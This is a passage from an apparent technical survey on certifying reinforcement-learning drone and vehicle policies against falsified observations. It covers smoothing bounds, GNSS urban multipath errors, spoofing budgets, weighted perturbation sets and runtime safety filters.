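| Switch, 4 agents, VDN | 0.015; 19.4 | 0.284 as printed; 14.4 | 0.036; 14.0 |
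| Switch, 4 agents, QMIX | 0.017; −20 | 0.023; −20 | 0.038; −20 |

The value 0.284 must be a misprint, perhaps for 0.0284. With σ = 0.06 and 10,000 samples, the certified radius could not exceed about 0.20 even if every sample agreed.

For VDN on Switch, raising σ from 0.03 to 0.10 more than doubles the radius but lowers the certified reward from 19.4 to 14.0. An actual attack at σ = 0.10 lowered the reward to 14.4, so the bound is close to what an attacker can achieve there. QMIX usually has larger radii than VDN but much lower rewards, which is another case of actions being stable but not good.

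All the radii are small because the least certain agent at the least certain step determines the result. At σ = 0.10, a radius of 0.031 means that the top action has a probability of only 62 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues leave teams to future work, but their theorem makes no assumption about how observations lead to the outcome. It therefore also applies to m drones if their observations are treated as one long observation and each drone adds its own independent noise. If the attacker can perturb each drone's observation by at most ε at each of T steps, the total budget is B = ε√(mT). For four drones over 100 steps, B = 20ε, so the 90.8 per cent guarantee in the earlier table holds for ε = 0.005.

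### Lower bounds for cautious objectives

An average can hide rare disasters. Li and colleagues therefore certify a risk-sensitive score for a single agent, which is approximately

mean reward + (β/2) · variance, with β below zero.

With β = −0.2, a policy with a mean reward of 10 and a variance of 9 scores about 9.1. The more negative β is, the more the score penalises unreliable policies.

The method estimates how far the attacker can move the distribution of whole episodes, then finds the lowest score that any distribution within that distance could have. To calculate the distance, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker falsifies only the first observation. They argue that this first error affects everything that follows, but their proof does not cover an attacker who also falsifies later observations.

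Bounds were computed for landing a simulated spacecraft, balancing a pole and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than policies trained on the average reward, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Too much caution lowered the bounds again. In the landing task, for example, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

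The repair task suggests a reason. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision, but repairing much too early wastes money.

The results at large budgets need careful interpretation. The landing task used σ = 0.05 and budgets of up to 1. Under the formula of Kumar and colleagues, an outcome with a 99 per cent probability without an attack has a guaranteed probability of only 5 per cent at a budget of 0.2.

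### Proving that no unsafe state is reached

The certificates above concern actions, rewards or probabilities, whereas Wu and colleagues certify the strict form of safety for a single vehicle over a short horizon. Their algorithm simulates the vehicle from a known starting state and computes, at each step, every action that an attacker with budget ε might be able to cause. The simulation follows each of these actions, branching when there is more than one. If no branch reaches an unsafe state within the horizon, the algorithm certifies ε and tries a larger value.

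The certificate holds even if the attacker changes the vehicle's actions, as long as every possible result is safe. Braking a second late on an empty road does not invalidate it, but would invalidate a certificate that required the vehicle to act at every step as it would without the attack.

For an L2 budget, the algorithm smooths the network that estimates the positions of other vehicles from the camera image. It takes the median of the noisy estimates instead of the most frequent action, so the guarantee again applies to the smoothed network.

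Wu and colleagues tested horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps in a highway simulator, where a state is unsafe if the vehicle collides with another or comes within one unit of it. The search stayed manageable because an attacker could cause only a few of the possible action sequences. At 15 steps, the algorithm explored less than a hundred-thousandth of the full tree. In the L∞ experiments, policies with no adversarial training or only standard adversarial training had no meaningful certified budget. A method that also trained the position estimates against attacks gave the best balance between certified safety and ordinary reward.

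The certificate holds for one starting state and requires a simulator that predicts the next state exactly. The search would be much harder for a team. If an attacker can make each of four drones take either of two actions, the search tree has 16 branches at every step.

### Arbitrary lies from a limited number of agents

A certificate that holds only within a small L2 radius does not cover a hacked drone that falsely reports being a kilometre away. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker change messages by any amount but limits how many it can change. In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker may corrupt fewer than half of them.

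During training, the agent learns to act on a random selection of k messages. In deployment, it runs the policy on every possible selection of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if the action is a number such as a speed.

Suppose a drone receives eight messages, two of them false. With k = 2, the policy proposes a speed for each of the 28 possible pairs, and 15 pairs contain no false message. More than half of the proposals are therefore based only on honest messages, so the median falls between the lowest and highest of those proposals, however extreme the false messages are. With k = 3, only 20 of the 56 possible selections contain no false message, so this argument fails. A larger k gives the policy more information for each proposal but tolerates fewer false messages.

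An honest majority can still lose a vote between discrete actions. If the 15 honest pairs split evenly between three actions, the other 13 can decide the outcome. The defence relies on honest messages containing overlapping information that leads to similar decisions.

It also covers only attacks on the messages, not attacks that falsify the drone's own sensors. It does not cover a small error in every message either, such as one from a shared positioning fault, because every message is then false.

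## Field measurements: where the size and shape of the budget come from

A certificate that covers every shift of up to ε protects a real drone only if the drone's errors stay within ε. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers often choose ε, the radius of the budget, by trial and error, and that a radius that suits one robot or training method may not suit another. Zongo and colleagues instead based the 60-metre position limit in their traffic model on reported satellite positioning errors in cities, which they put at 10 to 60 metres.

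### Satellite positioning between tall buildings

A receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, which it measures by the travel time of their signals. A building can block the direct signal so that only a reflection arrives, or a reflection can arrive together with the direct signal and distort it. In *Robust Positioning in the Presence of Multipath and NLOS GNSS Signals*, McGraw, Groves and Ashman call these effects the dominant source of positioning error in dense cities.

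Gutierrez, Gilabert and colleagues drove a car with a roof antenna through the centre of Columbus, Ohio, eight times over two days (*Multipath Mitigation via Clustering for Position Estimation Refinement in Urban Environments*). The mean horizontal error was about 18 metres on the stretch between the tallest buildings. At one moment they describe in detail, the error was 67 metres.

They then reduced the mean error to about 2 metres by changing how they chose satellites. Their program calculates a position from each of up to 1,024 combinations of satellites, finds where these positions cluster most densely, and uses the combination nearest the centre of that cluster. This cut the 67-metre error to 1.6 metres. The 2-metre average may be optimistic, however. The program needs an approximate position to predict which satellites the buildings block. Gutierrez and colleagues supplied the receiver's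 own estimate from satellite and motion sensors, which they also used as the true position when calculating the errors.

In *Statistical Analysis of GNSS Multipath Errors in Urban Canyons* (2025), Peretic, Gilabert and colleagues analysed 21,205 measured distances to single satellites. When the satellite was in direct view, the errors centred on zero and followed a bell curve. When a building blocked the view, the errors had a larger bias and more extreme values, especially in deep streets with similar buildings on both sides. They note that errors in single distances can reach tens or hundreds of metres, and can shift the reported position by about the width of the street. In Columbus that width is roughly 27 metres.

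Zongo and colleagues cite these two studies for their range, but both used the same model of receiver for eight laps of the same city over two days, so they probably describe the same drives. Peretic later compared different receivers and found that some produced extreme errors more often than others, so a budget measured with one receiver may not fit another. The two studies also used an antenna on a car, whereas a drone above the rooftops has a clearer view of the sky and should have smaller errors.

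The 67-metre error also shows that 60 metres is not a maximum. Because extreme errors have no obvious upper limit, a designer has to accept that some will exceed the budget. If 1 per cent of position reports exceed it and a drone receives one report per second, a ten-minute flight will include about six such reports on average. They are likely to come in runs, since the drone stays near the same buildings for several seconds.

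### Compared with the distance between drones

Zongo and colleagues set their own near-collision threshold of 100 metres for their simulation. Signal reflections depend on each receiver's surroundings, so the position errors of two drones can point in opposite directions. As with any per-agent budget ε, the controller must therefore keep the reported separation at 100 + 2ε metres or more.

| Position error of each drone (metres) | Reported separation needed (metres) |
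|---|---|
| 2, the mean with careful choice of satellites | 104 |
| 18, the mean without it | 136 |
| 60, the limit in the traffic model | 220 |
| 67, the single moment in Columbus | 234 |

The aircraft in the traffic model cruise at 20 metres per second and enter each route at least 30 seconds apart, so aircraft on the same route are at least 600 metres apart at cruising speed. Even 234 metres fits easily within that gap. The extra distance matters where routes cross or merge, because aircraft from different routes can arrive at the same time.

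With these errors, drones that rely on satellite positioning alone cannot fly in much closer formations. If each drone's position can be off by 18 metres, two drones that must stay 2 metres apart need reported positions at least 38 metres apart, so they could not fly side by side through a narrow gap.

### A spoofer does not stop at the ordinary error

A spoofer transmits false satellite signals. Zongo and colleagues cite field studies by Kerns and colleagues (2014) and Sathaye and colleagues (2022) for spoofing success rates of 5 to 40 per cent. These rates indicate how often an attack may work, but they don't provide a distance to use as the budget ε.

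Zongo and colleagues leave a gradual attack out of their model. In this attack, the spoofer first sends a signal that matches the authentic one. Once the receiver locks onto it, the spoofer moves the reported position slowly enough that the drone's apparent motion remains plausible.

A spoofer that shifts the reported position by 2 metres per second, the model's limit on speed errors, reaches the budget's 60-metre limit after 30 seconds. It can continue past that limit, which is based on reflections from buildings and does not constrain a spoofer. A drone takes about 500 seconds to fly a 10-kilometre route at cruising speed, and by the end the reported position could be a kilometre wrong.

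A budget for spoofing therefore has to come from a limit on the spoofer, and a detector can provide one. Suppose a drone also estimates its position by camera, with an error of at most 5 metres, and raises an alarm when the two positions differ by more than 25 metres. An undetected shift is then at most 30 metres, however long the attacker takes. This budget holds only if the attacker cannot also falsify the camera estimate, and the drone needs a safe response to the alarm.

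### Metres plus radians

The choice of ε also depends on units. If a state contains a position in metres and a heading in radians, an L2 ball of radius 1 allows a position error of 1 metre or a heading error of 57 degrees. If the designer records the heading in degrees instead, the same radius allows a heading error of only 1 degree.

Dividing each entry by its range, as Pattanaik and colleagues did, removes the units but may still give the wrong proportions, because the limits can be different percentages of their ranges. On a 10-kilometre route, the 60-metre limit for position is 0.6 per cent of the range. The aircraft fly at 7.5 to 36 metres per second, so the 2-metre-per-second limit for speed is 7 per cent of the range.

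The remedy is a weighted ball, or ellipsoid:

‖W(ŝ − s)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where s is the true state, ŝ is the false one and W is a matrix of weights. In the simplest case, W divides each entry by the largest error expected in it. For position along the route and speed, with ε = 1, the condition becomes

(position error / 60)² + (speed error / 2)² ≤ 1.

The attacker can shift the position by 60 metres if it leaves the speed unchanged, or the speed by 2 metres per second if it leaves the position unchanged. A shift of 48 metres and 1.2 metres per second uses the whole budget, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Shifting both to their limits would require a radius of √2, so a designer who expects the largest errors to occur together needs the larger ellipsoid or a box.

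The weights change which attack looks most dangerous. Suppose a drone loses 0.05 points of reward per metre of position error and 2 points per metre per second of speed error.

| Permitted errors | Worst position error | Worst speed error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 ball of radius 1 in raw units | 0.025 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 |
| Ellipsoid with ε = 1 | 36 m | 1.6 m/s | 5.0 |
| Box with limits of 60 m and 2 m/s | 60 m | 2.0 m/s | 7.0 |

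A test with the unweighted ball would hardly cover position errors. The earlier formulas for an L2 ball still apply to the ellipsoid if the designer first multiplies the state by W. For example, the first-order loss is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient with respect to the weighted state.

W can also represent errors that are larger in one direction than another. Suppose position errors reach 40 metres across a street but only 10 metres along it, and the street runs diagonally across the map. An ellipse can be rotated to match the street, but a box aligned with the map must extend 29 metres in each direction along both axes to contain that ellipse. The corners of the box then allow an error of 41 metres along the street, about four times the actual maximum.

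### Weights from what the policy can tolerate

Weights can come from measured errors or from the policy's sensitivity to each entry of the state. Chen and colleagues' test on the hopping robot showed that the same shift can be harmless in one entry and very harmful in another. The ranking of the entries also depended on the size of the shift, so weights that suit one radius can be wrong at another. At 0.2, shifting the robot's height reduced the mean reward from 3,548 to 2,169, while shifting the angular velocity of its torso, the most harmful choice at 0.4, reduced it only to 3,396.

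Chen and colleagues let the budget vary with the state and calculate it backwards from a tolerated loss β. They measure β in discounted reward, and look for the widest box around each state that keeps the attacked policy's loss within β. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the policy without an attack and record the states it visits.
2. In each state, estimate how steeply the expected reward falls when entry i shifts slightly, gᵢ, and how much faster the loss could grow with larger shifts, Mᵢ.
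3. Allow entry i to shift by up to (q − |gᵢ|)/Mᵢ in either direction, where q is a single number calculated from β and the recorded states.

With q = 0.5 and M = 2, an entry with g = 0.1 may shift by 0.2, while a more sensitive entry with g = 0.4 may shift by only 0.05. A larger β raises q and widens every interval.

The experiments covered three simulated robots, four training methods and four attackers. The table gives the largest loss that any attacker caused for one running robot. PPO is an ordinary training method, and the other three are designed to withstand false observations.

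| Training method | Discounted reward, no attack | Loss, L∞ ball with ε = 0.10 | Loss, L∞ ball with ε = 0.20 | Loss, β = 20 | Loss, β = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 253.5 | 399.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 1.4 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 102.0 | 259.1 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 8.8 | 44.4 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

The same ε can be harmless for one policy and severely damaging for another, while the tolerance β is a reasonable guide to the loss. The largest loss stayed within β in 77 per cent of the 48 settings. The method was less reliable at large tolerances. With β = 40, the loss exceeded the tolerance in 5 of 12 settings and reached 128 in the worst. Stronger attackers might have found more failures.

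Chen and colleagues average over states from unattacked runs, although an attacked robot ends up in other states. To compensate, they add a penalty for changes in the policy's behaviour, with a weight α that they choose by hand for each robot and training method. The results depend heavily on α. For WocaR-PPO on the hopping robot with β = 40, the loss was 189 at α = 0.15 and 22 at α = 0.20.

They also prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed β, but it is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³. With their discount factor γ of 0.99 and largest α of 0.25, the limit is about 2 million points even if no action is more than 1 point better or worse than the policy's average. The robots earn a few hundred points in total, so the tests are the only useful evidence that β controls the loss.

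Discounting can hide a serious failure late in an episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps from now counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. For SA-PPO on the hopping robot with β = 40, the strongest attack on the full reward lowered the discounted reward by 30 points, which was within the tolerance, but cut the undiscounted reward from 3,203 to 1,198. A drone that collides near the end of its route could also stay within a tolerance set on discounted reward.

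This approach reverses the usual order, in which the designer decides what an attacker can do and then measures the harm. A fragile policy receives a small budget, so it seems to lose little, however large the errors it will face in use. The result becomes useful for safety when the designer compares it with measured errors. If a policy can tolerate a position error of only 5 metres and the receiver's mean error is 18 metres, the policy is unfit for that receiver.

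### A filter that assumes the worst position

A designer can also use the budget during flight. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) added a filter to a policy trained on accurate observations, without retraining the policy. They used the same kind of simulated traffic as Zongo and colleagues, with about 65 aircraft per episode and the same limits on position and speed errors. They assumed headings were correct.

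In this study, a degradation level R between 0 and 1 multiplies the limits, so R = 0.5 allows shifts of up to 30 metres per coordinate. The attacker acts at every step and makes neighbours look further away and less likely to approach. R therefore controls the size of the false shift, whereas in Zongo and colleagues' training experiments it was the probability of a false shift.

The filter does not know R and assumes a fixed level, R_max. It moves the reported positions of each pair of aircraft towards each other by 60 × R_max metres per coordinate, and adjusts their speeds so that they approach as fast as the assumed errors allow. Zongo and Wei compared two uses of this pessimistic estimate:

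- The action filter checks a barrier condition one second ahead and, if the policy's action violates it, substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.
- The observation filter gives the pessimistic positions and speeds to the policy and lets it choose the action.

The action filter made no measurable difference at any R_max. The observation filter worked well at R_max = 0.7, which corresponds to an assumed error of 42 metres per coordinate. The table gives near-collisions per episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

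| Largest false shift per coordinate (metres) | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The filter reduced near-collisions by about 90 per cent on average and raised the average minimum separation from 250 to 375 metres. Without an attack it seemed to make matters slightly worse, but the difference is between 2 and 8 events in 100 episodes and could be due to chance.

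The assumed budget can be too small to protect aircraft, or so large that it makes them less safe. At R_max = 0.1, or 6 metres, the filter gave little protection once the real shifts reached 15 metres. At R_max = 1, when the observations were accurate, there were more near-collisions with the filter than without it. Too large a budget can also reduce speed. Zongo and Wei expect the filter to make aircraft slow down earlier and more often, but they did not measure the delay.

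They attribute the action filter's failure to its short horizon. The policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many seconds, and a rule that looks one second ahead interrupts those manoeuvres. They still see a case for action filters where regulators demand a formal guarantee, which the observation filter cannot give. In their tests, however, near-collisions continued even though an action that satisfied the barrier condition almost always existed. One reason may be that the filter's prediction assumes the neighbour keeps its speed.

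Another possible reason is the formula for the pessimistic positions, which both filters use. At R_max = 0.7, the printed formula gives the smallest possible separation only if the aircraft are at least 84 metres apart in both coordinates. If two aircraft are reported 10 metres apart in each coordinate, it moves them past each other and places them 105 metres apart. A safer version would stop moving each coordinate once the two positions coincide.

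The attack may also be milder than the budget allows. Under similar limits, Zongo and colleagues' ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode when false observations replaced 95 per cent of the true ones, compared with at most 0.67 here. Their attack could also falsify headings, and it switched between true and false observations. The 90 per cent reduction is therefore evidence about one attack at several sizes and does not establish the worst case at any of them.

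### Choosing and reporting a budget

These studies support the following procedure for drones that navigate by satellite:

1. Measure the errors of the receiver that the drones will carry, at the height and in the streets where they will fly, against an independent reference. Choose a high percentile for the budget and state how many reports exceed it and for how long.
2. Set the weights from those errors and publish W together with ε and the units. State which errors can reach their limits at the same time.
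3. Set a separate budget for deliberate attacks, based on the largest shift that the detector can miss. If there is no detector, do not present the ordinary error as a limit on a spoofer.
4. Calculate how large an error the policy tolerates in each entry, using a safety measure that does not discount late collisions. Compare the result with the first three steps, and change the policy, the sensor or the separation if it falls short.
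5. Test at zero, at the chosen budget, and at several values below and above it. Report near-collisions and delays at each value, and include attacks that pull the position steadily in one direction.
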